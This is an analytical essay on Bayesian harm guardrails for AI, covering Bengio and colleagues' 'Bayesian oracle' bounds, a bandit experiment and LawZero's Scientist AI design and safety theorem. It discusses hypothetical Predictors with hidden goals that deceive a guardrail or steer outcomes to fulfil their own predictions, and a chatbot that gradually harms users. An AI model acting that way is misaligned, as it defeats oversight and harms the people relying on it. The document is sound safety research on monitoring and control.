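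Using several proposers can help if they miss different theories. Suppose one network proposes V→S once in a million draws and another proposes it once in ten. Picking one of them at random for each draw raises the chance to about one in 20, and the importance weights remain correct if they are computed from this combined probability. If three proposers each miss a theory 10% of the time, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they are not.

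Different language models may not be independent. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Nineteen words were among the 30 most frequent answers of at least three models, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families tested. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave this similarity its popular name. The overlap doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, but it makes it unsafe to treat agreement between language models as independent evidence.

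Combining different sources of theories seems more promising. Murphy's agent starts from a list of textbook laws and adds theories generated by a language model, and the combination did far better than the list alone. He did not systematically compare language models. Random edits to existing theories are another source, one that doesn't depend on a language model's training data.

The most direct way to give every theory a chance is to choose some proposals uniformly at random. Like random steps in training, this quickly finds V→S among three graphs. With all the graphs on twenty variables, the method still satisfies the theorem but finds nothing in practice. There is no uniform distribution over programs of unlimited length, but the proposer could draw from the length-based prior instead. Even if a 40-bit program had 2^(−40) of that prior, it would come up this way only about once in 20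 trillion draws.

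## Does it help to block whenever any plausible theory predicts harm?

A guardrail that averages over theories needs the sampler to draw each one in roughly the right proportion. In the valve example, a sampler that drew V→S one time in ten estimated the risk at 4.8% instead of 14.4%, and the guardrail let the operator open the valve. A more cautious guardrail could ignore the proportions and use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. V→S predicts a 30% risk, so this guardrail would block the action whether the sampler drew V→S four times in nine or one time in a hundred.

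Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this rule is safe. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but the committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the most pessimistic member's estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the difficult part is deciding which ones to include.

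The paper assumes a possibly infinite list of theories that includes the true theory h*, which has a prior probability above zero. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to every proposed action. The "oracle" of the title is a system with access to the exact posterior.

### When the observations are independent

The first result applies when all the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The guardrail picks the "cautious" theory h̃, which has the largest product of posterior and harm:

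h̃ = the theory that maximises P(h | D) × P(harm | a, h)

Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations, N, the true risk is never higher than the risk under the cautious theory, h̃, which has the largest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough independent data, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. From then on, h̃ can differ from the true theory only if it predicts more harm.

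The theorem gives no value for N, so nobody can tell when the protection begins. It also applies only when the theories predict different data, and V→S and S→V predict the same passive records. Suppose again that V→S takes four more bits to write than S→V, so that after a long record their posteriors are 1/17 and 16/17 and stay there as the record grows. The products of harm probability and posterior are 1.76% for V→S (0.30 × 1/17) and 1.88% for S→V (0.02 × 16/17). The rule therefore picks S→V and gives a risk of 2%, which is below even the 3.6% average.

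### When they are not

An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are usually not independent. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any small number δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(h* | D) ≥ δ × P(h*) at every point in time.

The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by

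(average probability of z over all the theories) / P(z | h*).

Since h* is true, each z occurs with probability P(z | h*). Weighting the multipliers by these probabilities cancels the denominator, so the average multiplier is the sum of the average probabilities, which is at most 1. So W does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying and waiting.

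If the three valve graphs have equal priors and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the true graph's posterior never falls below 1/300. The paper gives an example showing that this lower bound can't be raised in general. One misleading early observation can reduce the true theory's posterior almost that far, and it stays there if later data don't distinguish the theory from its rivals.

The simplest way to use the floor is to divide the largest product of posterior and harm by δ × P(h*). In the valve example, the largest product is 13.3%, for V→S. Dividing it by 1/300 gives an upper limit of 4,000%, which is valid but useless because no probability can exceed 100%.

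A better rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps the plausible ones. Let S(h) be the posterior of h plus that of every theory ranked above it. Then h is plausible if

P(h | D) ≥ α × S(h),

where the designer chooses α. If α is below δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the plausible set, and

P(harm | a, h*) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, h) among the plausible theories.

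The true theory always passes the test because its posterior stays above α and S(h) can't exceed 1. The set of theories that pass is also finite, even if the list of theories is infinite.

With α at 0.003, all three valve graphs are plausible, the estimate is 30%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The guarantee covers every action at every time, so it doesn't weaken as the plant keeps running, but the risks of the actions the guardrail permits still add up.

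The rule also gives some protection when the meaning of "harm" is uncertain. Suppose one theory defines harm as an injury, and another defines it as an injury that the plant's clinic records. As long as the clinic records every injury, the data can't distinguish the two theories, and if α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. A guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions might give that theory too little weight to block the attempt.

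### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random pattern of ten on/off features, and a hidden list determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

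The machine explodes and the game ends if a reward exceeds a limit, roughly the average reward of the best arm. The agent is therefore drawn towards the dangerous arms, much as a company may be drawn to profitable risks. The game also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 games, using several risk thresholds.

| Guardrail | Risk it compares with the threshold | Result |
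|---|---|---|
| Average | Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Cautious theory | Risk under h̃ | Very cautious, although the data are not independent |
| Worst plausible theory | Highest risk in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |
| Cheating | Risk under the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a 10% threshold |

The threshold matters a lot even for the cheating guardrail, which uses the exact risks. An agent that takes a 10% risk of dying on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying by the end.

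With α close to zero, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent died often. Raising α increased reward at first, but at the 10% threshold, very high values reduced it because so many games ended early. In between, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes a little better or a little worse.

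Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without guardrails or deaths, the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but this was mostly due to the safer arms. When α was large, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, and a guardrail matters most for dangerous actions like these.

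The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to an average when the posterior is exact. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that the simulations are toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. The rule should be more useful when a neural sampler samples theories in the wrong proportions, but the experiment didn't test that.

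### What the rule requires of a sampler

The normaliser cancels from both sides of the plausibility test, so a program can use scores instead of posteriors. V→S scores 4, and only S→V, which also scores 4, could rank above it. Its share is therefore at least 4/8, far above 0.003, however rarely the sampler draws it.

Missing some other theory doesn't weaken the guarantee either. It can only make S(h) smaller, so a plausible theory that the sampler has found will still pass. The guarantee holds even if the sampler misses the true theory, provided it finds a plausible theory that predicts at least as much harm.

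However, the collapsed sampler finds only S→V and "no edge", and the highest risk under either is 2%. If V→S is true, the bound is false and the guardrail permits the action. The worst-case rule therefore doesn't require accurate frequencies, but it still requires the sampler to find the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk.

That may be harder than sampling from the posterior, because the theory can have a very small posterior probability. Even a perfect sampler needs about 1,000 draws for a 95% chance of producing a theory with a posterior probability of 0.3%. At the bandit's limit of 0.005%, it would need about 60,000. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

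### Searching for alarming theories

In February 2024, Bengio proposed searching directly for such theories. Given a proposed action a, a network would sample theories from P(h | harm, a, D), the posterior over theories if the action turned out to be harmful. Each theory's probability under this posterior is proportional to its score times the probability of harm it predicts.

| Graph | Score | Probability of harm | Product | Share of draws |
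|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| S→V | 4 | 2% | 0.08 | 6.2% |
| V→S | 4 | 30% | 1.20 | 92.3% |

The second sampler should therefore draw V→S 92% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary sampler. The difference is greater for less probable theories. If a theory with a posterior of one in 10,000 makes harm certain, and all the others give harm a probability of one in 10,000, the second sampler should draw the first theory half the time.

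The two samplers can also be checked against each other. The products add up to 1.30, and dividing by the ordinary normaliser, 9, gives 14.4%, the correct average risk. If the first sampler had collapsed and learned a normaliser of 5, but the second had found V→S, the ratio would be 26%, while the first sampler's theories would give a risk of 2%. Such a mismatch means that at least one sampler is wrong.

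If both samplers miss V→S, the ratio is 0.10/5, or 2%, and nothing looks wrong. This could easily happen in Bengio's 2024 plan, because one network would serve as both samplers, with different inputs. He notes that a theory missing from one would be missing from the other. A separately trained search, or one that edits known theories to add arrows into the harm variable, would be less likely to miss the same theories.

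The 2024 plan rejects an action if the product of posterior and harm for any one theory exceeds a threshold. This can miss a risk spread over many theories. Suppose the language has 100 versions of V→S with slightly different spike rates. Each version has a product of about 0.13%, far below a 5% threshold, but together they contribute 13.3 percentage points of risk. The plausible set has a similar problem, because splitting a theory lowers the prior of each version, and α has to fall with it. Treating V→S as one theory that averages over all the spike rates helps.

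As explained earlier, failing to find a plausible theory that predicts serious harm is weak evidence of safety, so Bengio would prefer a proof that none exists. A certificate that divides the theories into branches could provide one. Under the worst-case rule, an auditor can dismiss a branch if she proves either that every theory in it predicts a low risk or that none scores high enough to be plausible. She can immediately dismiss the branch in which the valve doesn't affect the pressure, because every theory in it predicts a low risk. Branches of arbitrary programs are still as hard to deal with as before.

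An agent that proposes actions makes the search's mistakes more dangerous. If the search wrongly clears one dangerous action in 1,000 and the agent considers 1,000 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The agent may prefer that action because its expected reward is high. Bengio lists such loopholes among the open problems. In the announcement of his GS AI seminars talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, he also asks whether training could create loopholes "with an optimistic bias regarding harm".

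### Far-fetched theories

A complete search would create the opposite problem. Any theory that fits the data can be given an exception, such as that the vessel will explode the next time someone opens the valve. The new theory predicts the past as well as the original does, so if the exception takes 30 bits to write, its posterior probability stays at about a billionth of the original's indefinitely.

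With α at 0.003, this theory is not plausible. But the guarantee requires α to be below δ × P(h*), and under a length-based prior, P(h*) halves with each bit in the true theory. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−303). The plausible set then includes any theory made by adding an exception of up to about 1,000 bits to a theory that dominates the posterior. In general, the exception can be about as long as the true theory. Almost any imaginary disaster is shorter than that, so a guardrail that searched this set thoroughly would block every action.

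Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this kind of construction in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to study AI systems that imitate trusted people. They give each model of the people a twin that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and differently afterwards. An open-minded imitator can't rule out the twins, so it can't rule out simple behaviour that the people would never show. More data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Their argument is about imitation, but it also applies to theories of harm.

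*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the Bayesian oracle paper, argues that confirming that the true theory is on the list means confirming that the world model is adequate, which is what the guarantee was supposed to provide. This is a fair objection to a small language for theories, such as acyclic graphs, which can't describe a plant with a feedback loop. A language that includes every program is much more likely to contain the true theory, but it requires an α so small that far-fetched theories determine which actions are blocked.

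A designer can avoid the dilemma by choosing a larger α from experience, as with the middle settings in the bandit experiment, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Even then, the rule is slow to permit an action. In the engineer's earlier test, the averaging guardrail permitted the action after ten openings without a spike. With α at 0.003, V→S stays in the plausible set until the seventeenth such opening, and the estimate remains 30% until then.

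Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by giving the agent a mentor. The agent takes enough of its most probable theories to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those theories. If the mentor seems likely to do considerably better, the agent lets the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof again assumes that the true theory is on the list, and the calculations are intractable in general. They also cite experiments by Gaskett from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

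*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on those predictions sometimes gave useful protection, but it could also keep the agent from finishing its tasks, and it required much more computation. The tests did not use a worst-case rule over explicit theories, so they are only indirect evidence about such a rule.

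### Reserving probability and declining to answer

Another option is to set aside some probability for "none of the above" and assume that harm is certain in that case. If the guardrail reserves a share r, its estimate becomes

(1 − r) × (risk over the sampled theories) + r.

Reserving 1% for missed theories raises the collapsed sampler's risk estimate from 2% to about 3%. This is below the 5% threshold, so the guardrail still permits the action, even though the sampler missed 44% of the posterior. Reserving 5% blocks the action, but it also blocks every other action, however safe, because the reserve alone reaches the threshold. Without good evidence about how much of the posterior was missed, a fixed reserve is therefore either too small to help or so large that the system is useless.

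A designer could instead let the reserve depend on the data by adding a catch-all theory in which every record is equally probable and updating its weight with Bayes' rule. But Bayes' rule would shift weight from the catch-all to any theory that fits the data well. With 1,000 hours of records like the original ten, S→V would make the data more than 10^79 times as probable as the catch-all would. The reserve would shrink to almost nothing even though V→S was still missing.

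The reserve can also reflect disagreement. Among the three valve graphs, the lowest probability of a dangerous spike is 2% and the lowest probability of no dangerous spike is 70%. These add up to 72%, and the system could treat the remaining 28% as a reason to ask a person. The collapsed sampler's two graphs give the same probabilities, so nothing remains. Cohen and colleagues likewise favour an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, though they can't yet test it because the exact version is intractable.

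Disagreement between separate searches is more informative, since it can reveal a theory that one of them missed. Suppose one search finds 20 plausible theories that predict harm, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The first search found half of the second's theories. If the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all such theories, so there are about 40, and both searches missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Searches that share a blind spot will make the estimate too low, so a small estimate is only weak evidence of safety. A large one is still a good reason to decline to act.

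Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. At the plant, keeping the valve closed might let the pressure build up. A plausible theory could then predict harm whether the operator opens the valve or not, and the worst-case rule would block both choices.

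## What does the current Scientist AI design sample, and does its safety argument cover missed hypotheses?

For each question, the current version of the Scientist AI samples a few relevant statements, such as "opening the valve raises the pressure", rather than complete theories of the world. A neural network then estimates how probable each statement is. Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero, who developed this design, argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Their argument is mainly about hidden goals, and it gives much less assurance against harm from a cause the system has overlooked.

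### Statements instead of whole theories

The system works with statements that are either true or false. Before training, a process called *contextualization* sorts the raw text. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of who said what and when. If an operator at the chemical plant writes "the valve caused another spike" in the log, the system learns as fact only that she wrote it. Whether the valve caused the spike is a latent variable, which the system writes in the same form as the factual statements so that people can ask about it directly. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

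The *Predictor*, Q, is a neural network that learns from these records. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. P_n denotes the exact posterior, where n is the number of records. The *Explainer*, another learned component, proposes latent statements relevant to the question. It can also arrange them in a chain or a directed acyclic graph, which shows how to break their joint probability into steps. The Predictor samples a truth value for each statement and uses these values to answer the question. The system then averages the answers over several samples.

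Suppose an operator asks whether opening the valve will cause a dangerous spike, and the Explainer proposes "opening the valve raises the pressure". An exact Predictor would give this statement a probability of 4/9, the posterior of V→S. It would put the risk at 30% if the statement is true and 2% if it is false, which gives the same weighted average of 14.4% as before.

Complete theories still exist in the mathematics. A causal model W gives every statement a mechanism, a rule that determines whether the statement is true from its causes and random noise. Because there are infinitely many statements, nobody can write out W as a list of mechanisms, so Bengio and colleagues treat it as a program that takes any statement as input and outputs its mechanism. The posterior P_n averages over all such programs, but the system never outputs one. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a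 generator and the Predictor an estimator, say users see "interpretable fragments of a world model".

They also say that predictions must pass through these readable fragments. The later paper by Bengio and colleagues is less strict and lets the Predictor answer immediately, without the Explainer. It compares this to quick intuition, and the longer route through the Explainer to slow, step-by-step reasoning.

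In DAG-GFlowNet, a neural network proposed the graphs but a formula scored them, so anyone with the data could check the scores. In the current Scientist AI design, a network supplies the probabilities too. An auditor can see that the Predictor gave a statement a probability of 4/9, but she can't calculate that number from the statement and the plant's records.

### Where a missed hypothesis goes

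Working with statements has an advantage that the paper doesn't state explicitly. If a sampler of whole theories never draws a theory, that theory gets no weight. But a statement is either true or false, and the case where it is false includes every alternative, even those nobody has named.

Suppose the Explainer overlooks the possibility that the valve raises the pressure, and proposes only "the pressure pushes the valve open". An exact Predictor would give this a probability of 4/9 and put the risk at 2% if it is true. If it is false, either V→S or "no edge" is correct, and V→S is four times as probable, so the risk is

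0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 24.4%.

The average is 4/9 × 0.02 + 5/9 × 0.244, which is again 14.4%. The answer is correct even though the explanation omits the possibility that the valve causes spikes. The rules of probability guarantee a correct answer for any statements the Explainer proposes, provided the Predictor is exact. This fits the paper's description of the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

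However, the 24.4% then comes entirely from the Predictor's weights. A reader would learn that the risk is high if the pressure doesn't push the valve open, but not why. If the Predictor has also failed to learn that the valve might raise the pressure, it will put the risk at 2% in both cases, so the average will be 2%, as with the collapsed sampler. The coverage problem has therefore moved from the sampler, whose theories people could read, to the Predictor's unreadable weights.

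A gap in the Explainer can also cause one in the Predictor. During training, the Predictor learns about unobserved causes by assigning probabilities to the latent statements that the Explainer proposes. If the Explainer never proposes a statement about the valve's effect, the Predictor isn't trained directly on that statement, although it may learn something from related ones.

### What the paper offers on coverage

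The most useful provision is that when a query involves a record of somebody claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its latent statements. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said this forces the network to estimate the probability that the claim is true, even in subjects such as psychology where there are few verified facts. So when the system learns from the operator's log entry, it has to consider whether the valve really caused the spike.

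This makes Bengio's earlier suggestion of giving the system every theory scientists have proposed part of training, but it doesn't help with a cause nobody has written about. The rule also applies only to queries that involve the claim. If somebody later asks about opening the valve without mentioning the log, the Explainer may omit the possibility, and the answer will depend on what the Predictor learned from the entry.

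The paper also defines *semantic coverage*, which concerns the possible readings of a statement rather than the possible theories. A Predictor has semantic coverage if it confidently excludes the intended reading of a statement only when the data rule that reading out. If "the valve is open" could refer to the valve's position or a command from the control room, the Predictor should allow for both. This makes a guardrail more cautious when one reading is dangerous. But a Predictor could interpret a question about spikes correctly and still miss one of their causes.

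Bengio and colleagues assume that the language contains at least one correct causal model with a prior above zero. This is more plausible than it would be for a language of acyclic graphs, because theirs includes computer code of any length. They also assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers come close to P_n on nearly all the queries people ask.

From this assumption they prove that confident errors become rare. With a tolerance of 5%, one kind of confident error is giving a probability below 2.5% when P_n is above 5%. The 2% answer about the valve would count, since the correct figure is 14.4%. Every error of this kind is off by more than 2.5 percentage points, and the assumption already implies that errors of that size become rare. The proof is therefore not independent evidence that the Predictor will find the important theories.

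The result also doesn't establish how much training is enough, and it measures errors as a share of all queries. If one query in a million is about a new type of valve, the Predictor could get every one of those wrong and still be right 99.9999% of the time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may remain overconfident on rare queries, much as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach new conditions.

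The training objective has to be zero only when the Predictor matches P_n on every query. Nobody can calculate P_n directly, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train by removing inconsistencies. But checking that the answers agree with one another and fit the data would not be enough. The collapsed sampler's probabilities are consistent with one another, because they are the posterior from the same data under a prior that gives V→S zero probability. S→V also fits the plant's record as well as V→S does. The objective would have to detect that the sampler's probabilities conflict with the actual prior, which gives V→S a positive probability.

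Bengio and colleagues suggest that people could inspect samples from the Explainer to check whether the explanations refer to facts about the world and not only to what people say. They also propose testing whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when a question is reworded or translated. These tests are sensible, but an inspector would notice a missing cause only if she thought of it herself.

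### How reusing words could fix their meaning

In a small theory of the lake, swapping the names "poison" and "low oxygen" wouldn't change any predictions about the fish. Bengio and colleagues expect a system that has learned from a great deal of text to be penalised for such a swap, because "poison" also appears in toxicology reports, factory manuals and crime stories. A network that used the word to mean low oxygen would either predict those texts badly or need a special rule that the word means something different in theories about lakes. That rule would make the theory longer, and the prior gives longer theories lower probability.

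The system also uses the same words for a latent statement and for people's claims about it, so "the lake contains poison" is connected to what people report, deny, measure and translate. Fornasiere and colleagues say that reusing words in many contexts anchors the variables' meanings.

The argument is convincing for a crude swap, but less so when two meanings agree in almost every case. A network that used "the valve is open" to mean that the control room had sent the command to open it would be wrong only when the valve stuck, and those cases might be too rare to affect training much. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor should be uncertain when the meaning is poorly anchored, but this needs to be tested.

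Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that it only partly solves the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it has learned about the world instead of what a person would say. The network may contain information that it can't express as a statement. Even if the words in its statements had exactly the right meanings, that would help people understand the explanations they were given but not find missing ones.

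### The safety theorem

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of H, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a threshold α compared with withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

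A guardrail is of little use if the Predictor has learned to deceive it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To avoid giving the Predictor any such incentive, training uses only a fixed set of past records and never rewards or penalises the Predictor for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*.

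They call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering at all. The increase is measured by P_n, so a hazard that P_n itself underestimates may not count. They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses and define two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
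- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the Predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad times the initial fraction of dangerous Predictors in that band. No initial fraction exceeds R_shell, so the chance is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over the bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion was dangerous in any band at the start, and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

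Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice, but they give reasons to expect both to be small. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many wrong safety judgements that all support the same outcome. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If each miss had a probability of 1% and the misses were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C_bad to be small because no training signal would lead towards the dangerous Predictors.

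The theorem is about Predictors that behave as if they had a harmful goal. It does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built around the Predictor, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) tells the public that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under stated conditions. It also says the argument rests on assumptions, gives no absolute guarantee and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

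### One omission, many errors

One missed hypothesis can cause several mistakes, for example when an overlooked cause affects many answers. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this case, but their definitions can be applied to it.

Suppose 1,000 plants use the same type of valve, and each operator will open it once unless the system withholds its answer. The posterior probability that opening the valve raises the pressure is 4/9. If it does, each opening has a 1% chance of rupturing the vessel. If it doesn't, or if the valve stays closed, the chance of a rupture is one in a million. The harmful event H is a rupture at any of the plants.

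| Predictor | Estimated effect of one answer on the probability of H | What the guardrail does | Probability of H according to P_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% | Withholds, if α allows the odds to double at most | 0.1% |
| Overlooks the valve's effect | Stays at 0.1% | Releases all 1,000 answers | About 44% |

The second Predictor counts as dangerous for any reasonable limit, because the definition depends on what happens and not on whether the Predictor has a goal. One omission makes all 1,000 of its safety judgements wrong in the same direction, and together these errors make a rupture likely. An outside observer could mistake them for coordination.

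If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the chance of making all 1,000 would be 10^(−2,000). But if they all come from missing the valve's effect, and one training run in 100 misses it, the chance is 1%. The design makes such shared errors more likely because it requires predictions about the future to reuse mechanisms learned from the past. The system is meant to generalise to new situations through this reuse, but a mistake about one mechanism can affect every prediction that uses it.

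The theorem still holds in this case, but the product C_bad × R_shell can't be smaller than the probability it bounds. If one run in 100 is dangerous, the product is at least 1%, so if R_shell were 10^(−2,000), C_bad would have to be at least 10^1,998. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but it is reassuring only if the product is small.

R_shell may not be small for omissions either. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors could be much more common within a band if their errors lie in directions that take up a lot of the band and hardly affect the loss. An omission could easily be such an error. V→S and S→V predict the same passive records, so a Predictor that overlooks one may have almost the same loss as one that considers both.

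Training could make omissions common even if they are rare among the random Predictors in a band. A system that seldom proposes a cause gets little practice at judging it, and this can happen without any signal about consequences. GFlowNets with different random starting points can miss the same modes, although none of them has a goal. The lack of a reward for causing harm is a good reason to doubt that training will find a scheming Predictor, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will produce one with a gap in its knowledge.

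Another requirement is that training give a certain share of its weight to safety queries, including every query whose answer could affect H. This offers some protection, since the valve questions would count. But if safety queries had 10% of the weight and one in a million of them was about this valve, an error on all the valve questions would affect only a ten-millionth of the total. The requirement also determines only which questions are used in training, not which causes the system considers when answering them. If the practical objective depends on the Explainer to find causes, wrong answers could still have a low loss.

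### Margins, abstention and the rarity of coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for errors in the Predictor. This helps if the Predictor gives too little weight to a danger. In the valve example, however, the Predictor estimates that opening the valve does not change the risk, so no threshold above zero would block the answer, and a threshold of exactly zero would block every answer.

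They also want the system to abstain when it is uncertain. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would give a confidence interval around each probability, and that if it failed to generalise to an unfamiliar subject, its confidence would be low. This would help if the Predictor had low confidence in its predictions about the new valve. But a missed theory can leave a system confidently wrong, as Bengio warned in 2024, and the neural estimates that Hermans and colleagues tested were often overconfident. The 2026 paper still lists an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's harm estimates as future work.

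The most persuasive reply is that a large error would have to fit with everything else the Predictor has learned. Engineering books and accident reports describe many valves that raised the pressure when opened, so a network trained on them would ignore this possibility at the 1,000 plants only if something led it to treat those plants differently. Sharing mechanisms helps here, because a common mechanism affects so many predictions that missing it should noticeably raise the loss.

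This makes the system less likely to overlook a familiar danger. It gives less protection against a cause that would explain the data well but is unlike anything in the training text, or one that becomes plausible only when several unusual conditions occur together. Omitting such a cause needn't contradict any other answer, so consistency checks might not detect the omission.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument that doesn't assume C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches P_n, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses P_n itself. This argument requires the Predictor to be accurate, so it has to account for every hypothesis that matters. It also requires that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

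LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This is true for missed hypotheses, since a Predictor that gave the valve's effect its proper weight would have blocked all 1,000 openings. But the system's safety therefore depends on the accuracy that the argument assumes.

### The untrusted prover

Fornasiere and colleagues defend separating the generator from the estimator with an analogy from computer science. They compare the generator to a powerful but untrusted *prover*, which produces arguments, and the estimator to a limited but trustworthy *verifier*, which checks them. In their view, it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading arguments, because the estimator can evaluate them neutrally.

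This works well when the prover has to show that something exists. If a prover claims that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check the claim without trusting the prover, and wrong factors will be caught. But if the prover gives no factors, the verifier can't conclude that 8,051 is prime.

Once the generator proposes a theory that predicts harm, the estimator can judge how plausible it is. But to show that an action is safe, the generator would have to establish that no such theory is missing. A verifier normally rejects a claim that the prover fails to prove, so an incomplete proof is harmless. The guardrail instead releases an answer unless the Predictor finds a sufficient increase in risk. If the generator omits a danger, the estimator can compensate only if it already takes that danger into account.

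A second generator could search for dangers that the first one missed. Fornasiere and colleagues cite research on debate between AI systems, which uses a similar idea, but the system they describe has one generator. Two generators trained on the same data might miss the same dangers.

### Experiments

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system step by step and plans to test each component at increasing scales. LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

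In the interview, which took place before the paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero could train small models from scratch, probably with fewer than 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and data. This would be much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. He thought the result would probably still be safe enough to be useful as a guardrail.

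In early work, the team found that fine-tuning existing open-weight models on any data lowered their scores on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks, which would make it harder to tell whether the new training reduces a model's real ability.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a different doubt. Most of the verified facts in the training data would come from mathematics, programs and science, but people would also ask the system about psychology and politics. Wiblin could imagine it generalising well to these subjects or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that a failure would show up as low confidence.

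Bengio and colleagues also propose testing the theorem's assumptions by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell or C_bad was larger than claimed, but finding none would not prove that they were small. Researchers would also recognise an omission only if they knew about the danger that the Predictor had missed.

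The experiments Bengio described would mainly measure honesty, deception and general ability. They could show that a Scientist AI is more honest than an ordinary model trained on the same data. But if both models missed the same cause of harm, comparing them would not reveal it.
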